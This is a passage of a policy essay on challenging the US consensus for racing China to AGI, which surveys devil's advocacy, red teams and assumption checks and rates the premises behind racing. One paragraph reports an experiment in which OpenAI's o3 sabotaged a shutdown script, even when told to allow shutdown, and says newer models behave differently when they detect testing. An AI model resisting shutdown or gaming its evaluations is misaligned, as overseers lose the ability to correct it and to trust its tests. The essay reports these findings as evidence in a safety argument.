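| Public against private statements | Who says different things in each setting | Only through people's own descriptions |
| Careers of dissenters | Whether dissent costs jobs or grants | Apparently not |

A list experiment estimates how many people hold an unpopular view without asking any of them to reveal it, even to the researcher. Half the respondents, chosen at random, see four ordinary statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "America does not need to reach AGI before China". If the first half agree with 2.0 statements on average and the second half with 2.4, about 40% of respondents agree with the sensitive one.

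But the method needs a large sample. If answers typically vary by about one statement, a sample of 495 would give a margin of error of about 18 points, so the 40% could be anything from 22% to 58%. A margin of five points would require more than 6,000 respondents. Cerny and Truex had 7,841 email addresses, so more than three-quarters of the people on their list would have to answer.

Pluralistic ignorance is easier to measure. Each respondent says anonymously whether she holds a view, then estimates what percentage of her colleagues hold it. Of the 100 analysts in the example, 40% would say they believed in the race, but the average estimate would be about 85%. Researchers could add these two questions to an existing poll of specialists, such as the one on the state of US–China relations that Lin, Hart and colleagues ran for CSIS (*Surveying the Experts*, 2026).

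A study of careers would be the best way to tell punishment from criticism. Researchers could pick people who publicly questioned the AI race in 2024 and 2025 and match each with a supporter of similar seniority and background. Five years later, they would compare the two groups' jobs, grants, clearances and invitations to testify. They would need to ask which posts each person had applied for, since some critics don't want to work in government. They would also need to trace people who had left the field, a group that Cerny and Truex acknowledge their own study mostly missed.

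## Choosing a method of challenge

An organisation that wants its view tested can make criticism part of someone's job, so that the test doesn't depend on a doubter volunteering. Four methods are common. A group can list and rate the premises behind its view (a key assumptions check), assign a member to argue against it (devil's advocacy), have separate teams build rival cases, or set up a red team to attack its plan or to reason as the adversary would. These methods suit different faults, so if everyone in a group has relied on one report, for example, a devil's advocate who has read only that report won't add much.

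### Janis's remedies

Irving Janis followed his theory of groupthink with nine recommendations, most of which only change how a leader runs meetings:

- The leader asks every member to act as a critic and accepts criticism of his own views.
- The leader doesn't reveal a preference at the start.
- Several groups with different leaders work on the same question.
- The group sometimes splits into subgroups, which then argue out their differences.
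- Members discuss the question with trusted colleagues outside the group and report back.
- Outside experts attend meetings and challenge the members.
- At least one member plays devil's advocate at each meeting.
- If the decision concerns a rival country, the group spends substantial time on that country's warning signals and on different readings of its intentions.
- After a provisional agreement, the group holds a "second chance" meeting for remaining doubts.

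Janis acknowledged that these nine steps have drawbacks. Outsiders may leak, long debates are dangerous in a crisis, and several groups working on one question may each expect another to catch the mistakes. Nobody seems to have tested the steps together. The advice that leaders should hold back their own views has the best support, since the effect of leadership was the most consistent finding in tests of his model.

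### The key assumptions check

The best-known instructions are in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a 2009 manual for intelligence analysts. The check has four steps:

1. Write down the current conclusion where everyone can see it.
2. List every premise that must be true for the conclusion to hold, including premises nobody has stated.
3. Challenge each one by asking why it must be true and whether it would hold under all conditions.
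4. Keep only the premises that the conclusion can't do without, and note what information would undermine them.

For each remaining premise, the analysts ask how confident they are in it and why, whether it was once true but no longer is, and how much the conclusion would change if it were false.

The CIA's example is the 2002 hunt for the Washington sniper. Many people assumed that the killer was a white man with military experience, acting alone and driving a white van. The killers were a Black man and a Black teenager in a blue car, though the man had served in the army. Checking these assumptions couldn't have identified them, but it might have made investigators less likely to ignore other vehicles.

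*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND review by Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), describes a real use of the check. In a CIA paper, analysts identified four assumptions beneath a widely shared judgement. They weighed the evidence for and against each one, noted gaps in the information and worked out what would follow if the assumption were wrong. In an appendix, they gave their confidence in each assumption and recorded dissenting views. The reviewers thought the paper would be most useful to specialists and less useful to a senior official who wanted a single forecast.

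Rating the premises separately can also show that an argument is weaker than it seems. If a conclusion needs five independent premises and each is 80% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only about 33% (0.8⁵). The chance is higher if the premises tend to be true together, but it can't exceed 80%.

A group can do a first check in an afternoon. The check's main weakness is that members rate their own beliefs and may never list a premise that none of them has thought to question. Inviting an outsider to add to the list before anyone rates it should help. The check is most useful at the start of a project, or when a conclusion has stood for years and people have forgotten why they accepted it.

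### Devil's advocacy

In the CIA's version of devil's advocacy, the advocate first sets out the main judgement, its assumptions and the evidence for it, then picks the assumptions that look weakest and checks whether the evidence behind them is unreliable, incomplete or the result of deception. Finally, the advocate presents the contrary evidence to the group and, if the flaws are serious, writes a separate paper arguing for another conclusion. The paper needs a clear label so that readers don't mistake it for the official view.

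Experiments suggest that assigning people to challenge a recommendation works better than ordinary discussion. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared three ways for a small group to work on a business problem. In devil's advocacy, some members made a recommendation and the others criticised it. In structured debate, which researchers call dialectical inquiry, the critics also had to build a rival recommendation on opposing assumptions. The consensus groups talked until everyone could accept an answer.

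Both conflict methods led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and structured debate led to the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together and to accept their group's decision. Testing a decision through conflict may therefore make it harder for a leader to get people to carry it out.

*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) suggested why conflict helped. Groups that used either conflict method did better than their average member, whereas consensus groups did not. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) repeated the comparison with middle managers who worked on strategic planning. The conflict methods again did better, so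 the earlier result probably wasn't due to the participants' inexperience.

Researchers disagree about whether devil's advocacy or structured debate works better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than structured debate, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer. In Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, devil's advocacy had a clear advantage over relying on an expert's unchallenged advice, but structured debate did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, later described the research as favouring both methods.

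These experiments involved business problems and a few hours of work, and judges rated the answers because nobody could see how the decisions would have turned out. However, De Dreu and Weingart (2003) pooled studies of teams in real workplaces and found that teams that disagreed more about their tasks tended to perform worse. The disagreement may not have caused the poor performance, since failing teams have more to argue about.

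The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether a devil's advocate works as well as someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments she and her colleagues published in 2001. Participants thought they were discussing a compensation case with three other people, but the researchers had written the others' arguments in advance. Each participant favoured low compensation and learned that two of the others agreed. In one condition, the third person agreed too. In the other two conditions, the third person argued for high compensation, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases.

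When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view, while those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides. In another experiment, groups found more and better solutions with a sincere dissenter than with a devil's advocate, even when they knew that the advocate believed the view he was arguing for.

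In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth argues that a person who truly believes something different stimulates other people's thinking, but nobody can have a real argument with someone who is pretending. She adds that a single challenge to a unanimous majority frees others to speak, even if the challenger is wrong.

Her results are compatible with Schwenk's, because a devil's advocate may be better than no opposition and still worse than a sincere opponent. So an organiser should look for real doubters first, perhaps with the anonymous questions that would also reveal pluralistic ignorance, and assign the role only if there are none. But the role can help people who fear for their careers, because they can criticise the consensus and say they were only doing their job. A group could also protect doubters, and keep the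 arguments sincere, by asking several of them to write a joint case anonymously, though none of these experiments tested this.

Israel has the best-known permanent devil's advocate. Before Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria wouldn't fight without Egypt. After the war, military intelligence set up an office to argue against its own assessments. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of military intelligence's research division, describes the office in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). The staff are experienced officers whom the other analysts respect, and they send their memos directly to the head of military intelligence and to major decision makers. The staff also write about sudden changes that the defence establishment considers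 unlikely.

Kuperwasser was describing his own organisation, so his praise for the office isn't independent evidence that it works. The office already existed in October 2023, when Hamas's attack took Israel by surprise. It may have prevented other mistakes, but having such an office was not enough to prevent this one.

Leaders can also turn a sincere dissenter into a devil's advocate. George Ball, a senior State Department official, opposed the escalation in Vietnam. James Thomson, who worked in government at the time, recalled in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) that colleagues came to treat Ball as the in-house devil's advocate. They heard him out and felt they had considered the other side, and the escalation continued. If Nemeth is right, the label may have made his arguments less persuasive.

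### Competing analysis by separate teams

Devil's advocacy starts from the group's own conclusion, but if people already hold two strong views, the CIA recommends Team A/Team B analysis, a contest between separate teams. Each team gathers the evidence for its view, identifies missing information that could help its case, and sets out its assumptions and reasoning. The teams then present their cases to an independent jury of colleagues, question each other and reply. The jury judges the arguments and recommends further research.

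A contest between two teams of analysts before a jury takes far more work than a check or a single advocate, and may last weeks. It makes sense for a major decision or a long dispute in which each side has stopped listening to the other. The organiser also has to tell readers whether the teams really disagree or are arguing assigned positions. Artner and colleagues couldn't tell which was true of a CIA paper they reviewed in this format. The paper also didn't list events that would show which team was right.

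The method takes its name from a 1976 exercise that shows how much the choice of members matters. Critics of the CIA, including members of the president's intelligence advisory board, thought it was underestimating Soviet strategic forces. They had some grounds, since in the 1960s the agency had underestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would build. George H. W. Bush, then the CIA's director, let three panels of outsiders, together called Team B, work from the agency's secret data. Two studied air defences and missile accuracy. The third, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, studied Soviet objectives.

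The organisers deliberately chose hawks for the panel on objectives. In the panel's report, it described its members as "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat". The panel concluded that the CIA had been too optimistic.

Anne Hessing Cahn compared the panel's claims with later evidence in *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment* (1993). The panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235. The panel's reasoning also allowed a lack of evidence to count as support for a threat. It found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, yet suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one.

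In 1989 the CIA found that its own assessments from 1974 to 1986 had also overstated how fast the Soviet Union was modernising its strategic forces. Team B had therefore pressed the agency to raise estimates that were already too high, and no panel had argued for lowering them. Pipes defended the exercise as a correction to analysts who assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. It was legitimate to challenge that assumption, but the challengers didn't all have to share the same outlook.

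A review of Chinese intentions could fail for the same reason if its organisers recruited only China hawks, or only critics of the racing consensus. The organisers could ask candidates for their probability estimates, then choose people whose estimates fall above and below the existing one.

### Red teams

Some red teams attack a plan, and others reason as the adversary would. The CIA's primer covers the second kind. The organiser recruits people who know the adversary's language, culture and working environment. Members write in the first person as the foreign leader or organisation they represent. They ask what they would worry about in that position, whom they would trust and how they would interpret incoming news. They also draft the decisions and policy papers the adversary might produce.

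A red team on China's AI policy could write papers from the viewpoint of Chinese planners responding to a new American export rule. The planners might decide to build a giant computing cluster, fund domestic chipmakers or wait for Washington to change its policy. The papers would show which responses make sense from Beijing's position, though not which one Beijing will choose. The method guards against mirror imaging, the assumption that foreign leaders will behave as one's own would. Assembling such a team takes time, and members with the wrong expertise may only reproduce American assumptions about Chinese officials.

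The main experiments on devil's advocacy and structured debate didn't test red teams, so the evidence for red teams comes mostly from individual cases. In one of the best known, the US military's Millennium Challenge exercise of 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper played the enemy commander. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic surveillance, and sank 16 American warships in a simulated surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what his forces could do, and he gave up command in protest. The organisers had reasons to continue, since thousands of people were there to train and the exercise was also meant to test other things. But the rest of the exercise could no longer show whether the American plan would work against an enemy who was free to respond.

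### The Iraq case and Jervis's objection

The choice of method depends on what has gone wrong, and people may disagree about that even after a full investigation. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no weapons stockpiles or active nuclear programme.

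In its July 2004 report, the Senate Intelligence Committee found that analysts, collectors and managers shared a "collective presumption" that Iraq had active weapons programmes. It said this groupthink led them to treat ambiguous evidence as conclusive and play down contrary evidence. According to the committee, the presumption was so strong that the agencies didn't use their formal methods of challenge, such as red teams and devil's advocacy.

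The political scientist Robert Jervis objected to this diagnosis in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006). Janis's theory concerns small, cohesive groups, but the people who worked on Iraq were spread across several large agencies. They also disagreed openly about important evidence. Energy Department experts doubted that aluminium tubes Iraq had bought were for enriching uranium, and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme.

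Jervis thought the agencies believed Saddam Hussein had the weapons mainly because it was plausible. Saddam had used chemical weapons before, had hidden programmes from inspectors and seemed to have good reasons to want more. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also thought he had some. Jervis thought better methods would have made the estimate less certain but probably wouldn't have reversed it. He still criticised the analysts for not explaining how much their conclusion rested on plausibility rather than direct evidence.

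If the senators were right, the agencies needed people to voice dissent. Jervis thought they already had some. In that case, they would have gained more from a key assumptions check, which could have shown how much their conclusions depended on their beliefs about Saddam. Neither method would have been enough to test the claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. That claim relied heavily on one defector, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied. Someone had to trace the reports to their source to discover how little independent support the claim had.

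The racing consensus could resemble the Iraq estimate as Jervis described it. China is a rival that invests heavily in AI, so it is plausible that Beijing wants to build AGI first. An official who finds this obvious may not notice that the belief rests more on China's general rivalry with America than on evidence about AGI.

### Whether structured methods improve judgement

In 2004, after the intelligence failures over the 2001 attacks and Iraq, Congress passed a law requiring intelligence agencies to challenge their own conclusions through alternative analysis, such as red teaming. The agencies have since trained thousands of analysts in structured analytic techniques, such as the key assumptions check, but have done much less to find out whether these techniques work.

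Artner and colleagues examined 63 intelligence papers and found explicit use of structured methods in 18 of them (29%). These were 6 of 29 CIA assessments, 4 of 14 National Intelligence Council papers and 8 of 20 other papers from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The papers that used the methods generally considered a wider range of outcomes. Most of the others assumed that current trends would continue, though many contained excellent analysis.

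This is modest support. The reviewers judged the quality of the papers themselves and didn't measure whether the papers' forecasts came true. Analysts may also have used the methods mainly on subjects already suited to several scenarios. The reviewers called their study a pilot and warned against generalising from it.

They also summarised earlier tests, which had mixed results. In a 2000 study of military analysts, structured hypothesis testing greatly improved accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in another. Some academic studies found that devil's advocacy made people more confident in the conclusion they already preferred, as Nemeth's results would suggest. Analysts told the reviewers that the methods took too much time. In a separate survey of 80 analysts at one agency, about a third said they never used the methods.

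Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock made the most thorough criticism of structured analytic techniques in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018). Mandel and Tetlock restated it that year in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, writing that agencies had adopted the techniques because they sounded sensible and influential people endorsed them. They quote Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer who developed one of the best-known techniques. When others proposed to test his technique, he replied that if an experiment didn't copy the agencies' practice exactly, he would be "inclined to ignore it and stick with my common sense judgment".

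One objection to methods of challenge is that bias can run in either direction. Agencies warn analysts against overconfidence, but some studies of intelligence forecasts have found underconfidence. An analyst who assigns a 75% probability to events that happen 90% of the time will do worse after a warning to be less sure. Similarly, a devil's advocate who always argues that Washington exaggerates the Chinese threat will improve a group's judgement only if the group does exaggerate it.

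The other main objection concerns noise, meaning random differences between judgements of the same evidence. In Heuer's technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts fill in a grid showing how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis. But the instructions don't define "consistent". One analyst may ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, while another may ask how likely the hypothesis is given the evidence. Each cell is another chance for them to differ, but the finished grid still looks objective.

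A later test with intelligence analysts gives this criticism some support. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave the same probability problem to analysts who had just learned Heuer's technique and to colleagues who used their own reasoning. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate. The researchers then cut the average error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and averaging them across analysts.

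The result doesn't transfer directly to the four methods here, because filling in Heuer's grid is a different exercise from listing premises or forming rival teams. The problem also had a known correct answer, and nobody can yet score people's views on the AI race against one. The four methods can still show which premises lack evidence, though they haven't been proven to make forecasts more accurate. A group that has collected its members' probabilities should average them as well as debate them, because averaging takes little effort and has better experimental support than most of the techniques.

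### Matching the method to the fault

The key assumptions check is usually the best place to start because it takes the least effort and shows where more is needed. If the whole case turns out to depend on what Beijing wants, the next step is a red team that includes China specialists. If it depends on whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage, two teams could argue the point before a jury.

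Separate teams can still rely on the same sources, so someone has to trace those sources first and give the teams access to different data or methods. A red team can supply missing expertise only if its members have it.

Any of the four methods can become a ritual with no real chance of changing the group's mind. One warning sign is that the challenge starts after the leader has announced the decision, when it can do little except improve the wording. Another is that the group cites the exercise as proof of open-mindedness but can't name an objection that changed anything. A sound conclusion may survive several challenges, but serious ones should at least change how confident the group is, what it plans to monitor or how it states its case. To guard against ritual, the organiser can ask the group to write down beforehand what finding would change its conclusion, and to publish its answer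 to each objection afterwards.

| Fault | Method to try | What it needs | Sign that it has become ritual |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dissent | A sincere doubter, or a devil's advocate if there is none | Full access to the evidence and the leader, and protection for the critic | The same person objects every time, and the group listens politely and moves on |
| Shared sources | Separate teams, after someone has traced the sources | Different data or methods, members on both sides of the current estimate, and a neutral jury | Both teams cite the same reports, or the challengers all lean one way |
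| Unstated premises | Key assumptions check | A written list, a confidence rating for each premise, and an outsider who can add to the list | Every premise gets a high rating, and nobody can say what would lower it |
| Missing expertise | Red team that includes specialists | People who know the adversary's language and institutions, and time to prepare | Members have no special knowledge of the adversary, or the organisers change the rules when the red team wins |

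## Working through the assumptions behind the case for racing

Public evidence in late 2026 doesn't fully support any of the five premises checked here. These are the four that don't concern Chinese intentions and a fifth that advocates often leave unstated, which is that racing makes the winner safer. "Unsupported" means that nobody has given good evidence for a premise, though it could still be true.

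| Premise | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Very powerful AI is near | Supported with caveats | Progress is fast, but forecasts differ by decades |
| Being first gives a lasting advantage | Unsupported | Rivals have followed within months, and nobody has shown that this would stop |
| Chip controls preserve the lead | Supported with caveats | They limit China's computing power, but their effect in months is unclear |
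| Racing makes the winner safer | Unsupported | Speed leaves less time for safety work on each generation of models |
| Nobody could verify a mutual slowdown | Supported with caveats | Secret research would be hard to detect, but very large computing clusters less so |

### Whether very powerful AI is near

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index of AI capability. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points for models that don't reason step by step. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 writes that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months.

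But nobody knows what score on such an index would amount to AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have shortened since then, and many people now expect AGI within a decade.

The premise's rating is therefore "supported with caveats." The rating would rise if an AI system finished months-long research projects without help, and fall if there were no progress on the index for a year or more.

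### Whether being first gives a lasting advantage

Chinese labs have so far followed American ones within months. Advocates of racing can reply that this will change once AI systems do most AI research. Suppose an American lab is seven months ahead when that happens, and its research then becomes three times as fast. By the time its Chinese rival reaches the same point seven months later, the American lab has made progress that would have taken 21 months at the old speed. The gap in capability has tripled, although the rival is still seven months behind on the calendar. If research kept getting faster, the gap in capability would keep growing.

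Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether such a gap would be enough. In *Against racing to AGI*, they imagine AI progress as a series of levels. An AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29, so a decisive strategic advantage may require a very large lead. They give several reasons why a large lead would be hard to get:

- Catching up may be easier than pushing the frontier forward, partly because followers can distil the leader's models.
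- Rivals can steal the model itself. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, people generally put AI companies at level two or three, and only level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state.
- A country that expected a rival to dominate it could sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres.

Even a large lead might not let a country impose its will. Mateusz, who wrote about the race for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States failed in Vietnam and Afghanistan against much weaker opponents. Mateusz also separates two claims that advocates tend to merge. Someone can accept that some possible AI would give a superpower world domination but doubt that the United States could build it soon enough to justify the investment.

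Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to domination. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that protect a nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, and suggest that people guessing what a superintelligence could do may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

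History doesn't settle the matter either. Graylin notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. That is much longer than today's lead in AI, so a monopoly can last long enough to be useful. But America didn't gain lasting dominance over the Soviet Union in that time.

Some people who want to compete with China also doubt this premise. Drexel describes China as an "aggressive fast follower" and thinks neither country is likely to win a decisive lead and keep it. Colin Kahl of Stanford University argues in *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, that the contest has no single finish line. He thinks America could lead in the most advanced models while China leads in spreading cheaper models abroad and putting AI into factories and machines.

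Recent rankings show how quickly the gap between Chinese and American AI models can narrow and widen again. The Associated Press' *China Closes the Technology Gap With the US* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July, shortly after its release, but had fallen to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models.

All of this happened while people still directed most AI research, so it is only weak evidence about what would happen once AI took over that work. But advocates have so far supported their prediction mostly with argument rather than evidence, so the premise is unsupported. The rating would rise if the measured gap grew over several generations of models after AI had taken over most research, even though Chinese labs were trying to copy the leader. It would also rise if someone showed publicly how large a gap would defeat a nuclear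 deterrent. If Chinese labs still caught up within months after AI had taken over most research, the premise would probably be false.

### How large the lead is

Estimates of the American lead range from a few weeks to more than half a year. Some sources give it as a percentage.

The main estimates of how many months China trails the US in AI come from Epoch AI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The British institute estimates that the best Chinese open-weight models are four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

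Bloomberg Intelligence put the US lead over China in AI at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3% in October. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed".

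| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models, 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Chinese open-weight models and closed frontier models, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Graylin | Chinese and American frontier models, 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
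| Bloomberg Intelligence | Chinese and American models, June 2026 | 6% |
| Stanford AI Index | Best Chinese and American models, March 2026 | 2.7% |
| China Daily | Top Chinese and American models, October 2026 | About 3% |

The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to recent American models such as Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI thought it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI used nine benchmarks, including two that developers couldn't have trained on. A model can score well on public tests partly because the questions, or similar ones, were in its training data.

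The size of the gap also depends on the subject tested. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but was further behind in cybersecurity and abstract reasoning. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a ranking by the model-comparison site Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Opus 4.8 was 49 days old, so that ranking alone suggests a gap of seven weeks or less. But British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. That finding is less certain because CAISI estimated the model's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

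Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones can differ even within a single index. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months. At the index's usual rate of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. Both estimates can be right if the best models have recently improved in jumps.

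The measured gap also depends on timing. It will be smaller the week after a Chinese release than after the next American one. The testers also disagree about the trend. CAISI says the gap is widening, the British institute says it is narrowing, and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis shows it holding fairly steady.

Some of these estimates aren't independent, and some come from sources with an interest in the answer. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief gives the same two to three months as Graylin and argues for it in very similar words, so the two should probably count as one estimate. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants to lead, and China Daily belongs to the Chinese government, which wants to catch up. Epoch AI, CAISI and the British institute give the most useful estimates because they published their methods or ran their own tests. Their estimates suggest a US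 lead of roughly four to eight months.

### Whether chip controls preserve the lead

The best evidence for the controls is the difference in computing power. Kahl writes that American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%. That lets American companies train larger models and serve more customers.

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) makes one of the strongest cases for going further. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They want America to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and trained staff. They cite estimates that these chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years, and think strict enforcement could extend it to ten.

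They also describe serious failures in the current controls. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters reviewed more than 50 tender documents and found at least 11 Chinese organisations trying to use restricted chips through cloud services instead of buying them.

The main argument against the controls is that China's models improved anyway. Graylin writes that the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening the rules. But it might have shrunk faster without the controls. Washington also began allowing H200 sales in December 2025, so the past year is a poor test of strict controls.

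Chinese labs may also need fewer chips to follow American labs than American labs need to lead. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though Osmonbekov (*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, 2026) reports that analysts don't think this is the only explanation for their progress. Bloomberg Intelligence says Chinese companies have also chosen more efficient methods, sometimes sacrificing performance. To the extent that copying and efficiency explain their progress, chip controls will limit the quality of Chinese models less than the number of people who can use them.

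The premise is supported with caveats, because the controls clearly restrict something China needs. The stronger claim that they decide who reaches AGI first is unsupported. It would help to compare Chinese labs with labs elsewhere that also trail the Americans but can buy any chip they can afford. If both groups trail by the same amount, a shortage of chips probably isn't what holds China back. The rating would rise if Chinese labs fell further behind over the next year or two, after the November 2026 rule on renting computing power, while the other labs did not.

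Not all critics of the race oppose the controls. Kahl worries that selling the H200 to China will help Chinese companies spread their technology abroad.

### Whether racing makes the winner safer

Besides claiming that a lead gives more time for safety work, advocates make two main arguments. The first is that if a democracy wins the race, it would prevent an authoritarian government from using AI to dominate the world. The second is that alignment research, which tries to make AI do what people intend, depends on powerful AI, because researchers need advanced models to study and can also use them to help with the research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both made this part of their safety plans.

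Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the alignment argument fairly and reply with a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The model compares the capability of a lab's AI with the highest level of capability the lab could handle safely. If the AI is about to exceed that level, the lab has to stop. Much safety research consists of tests that warn when this is happening, but the warning is of little use to a lab that can't risk stopping because it is racing.

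Speed also reduces the time for research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. They may have better AI tools, but a lab in a race has a strong incentive to use those tools to build the next model instead.

Alignment would also solve only part of the problem. Even an AI that obeys its owners could help a small group seize power. A rival that feared domination might start a war to prevent it. Nuclear deterrence could weaken if AI could find submarines, or if a government believed an enemy's AI could.

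Some prominent advocates of beating China accept part of this argument. Rendall and colleagues quote a paper that Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wrote with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. The three warn that officials in a race might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind a rival.

Current AI is too unreliable for that risk to look small. Dodge and Hochberg, who want America to go as fast as possible, cite a May 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, which tests AI for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven. Rendall and colleagues add that the newest models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, which makes safety tests harder to trust. These findings show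 that a winner couldn't assume it would control what it had built, though they don't show that racing caused the problems.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also model each country's choice as a game. Each country gets 3 points if neither races. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2 on the advocates' view, but only 1 once the extra dangers are included.

That correction alone doesn't remove the reason to race. Racing still scores higher whatever the rival does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0). The two authors say the exact numbers matter less than their order, and that they are unsure whether a country should race if it knows its rival will.

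The answer changes if a country that races alone could also lose control of its AI. Suppose this risk lowers the value of racing alone from 4 points to 2, and the rival races with probability *q*. Racing is then worth 2(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 2 − *q*, and holding back is worth 3(1 − *q*), so racing is better only if *q* is above one half. These numbers are made up, but an American official who takes loss of control seriously would likewise need to judge whether China is probably racing before making a sensible choice.

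The premise is unsupported. An American victory might be safer than a Chinese one, but that doesn't mean racing is safer than not racing. The rating would rise if outside testers confirmed that, during a period of close competition, safety methods repeatedly worked on new models before labs released them.

### Whether anyone could verify a mutual slowdown

Dodge and Hochberg think verification is close to impossible. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same AI model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any visible change. They also expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the agreement. They argue that China favours controls partly because it is behind and would benefit if everyone else slowed down.

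They disclose that Claude, an Anthropic model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, and that the ideas came from its conversation with one of the authors. The argument may still be right, but readers shouldn't treat it as the findings of specialists who had tested ways to verify an agreement.

Their historical examples are mostly about enforcement. They write that other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the political will to act. Verification worked well enough, but the treaty still failed. So even perfect inspections of data centres wouldn't be enough if neither government was prepared to respond to cheating.

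Dodge and Hochberg's proposal also depends on being able to track chips. They want Washington to control China's access to cloud computing and even to chips already in circulation. If officials could do that, they could probably also learn something about where China's largest computing clusters are. Verifying a slowdown would also require inspectors to see Chinese-made chips, and China would want to inspect American data centres in return. But it is hard to argue both that chips are traceable enough for strict export controls and that nobody could monitor them under a treaty.

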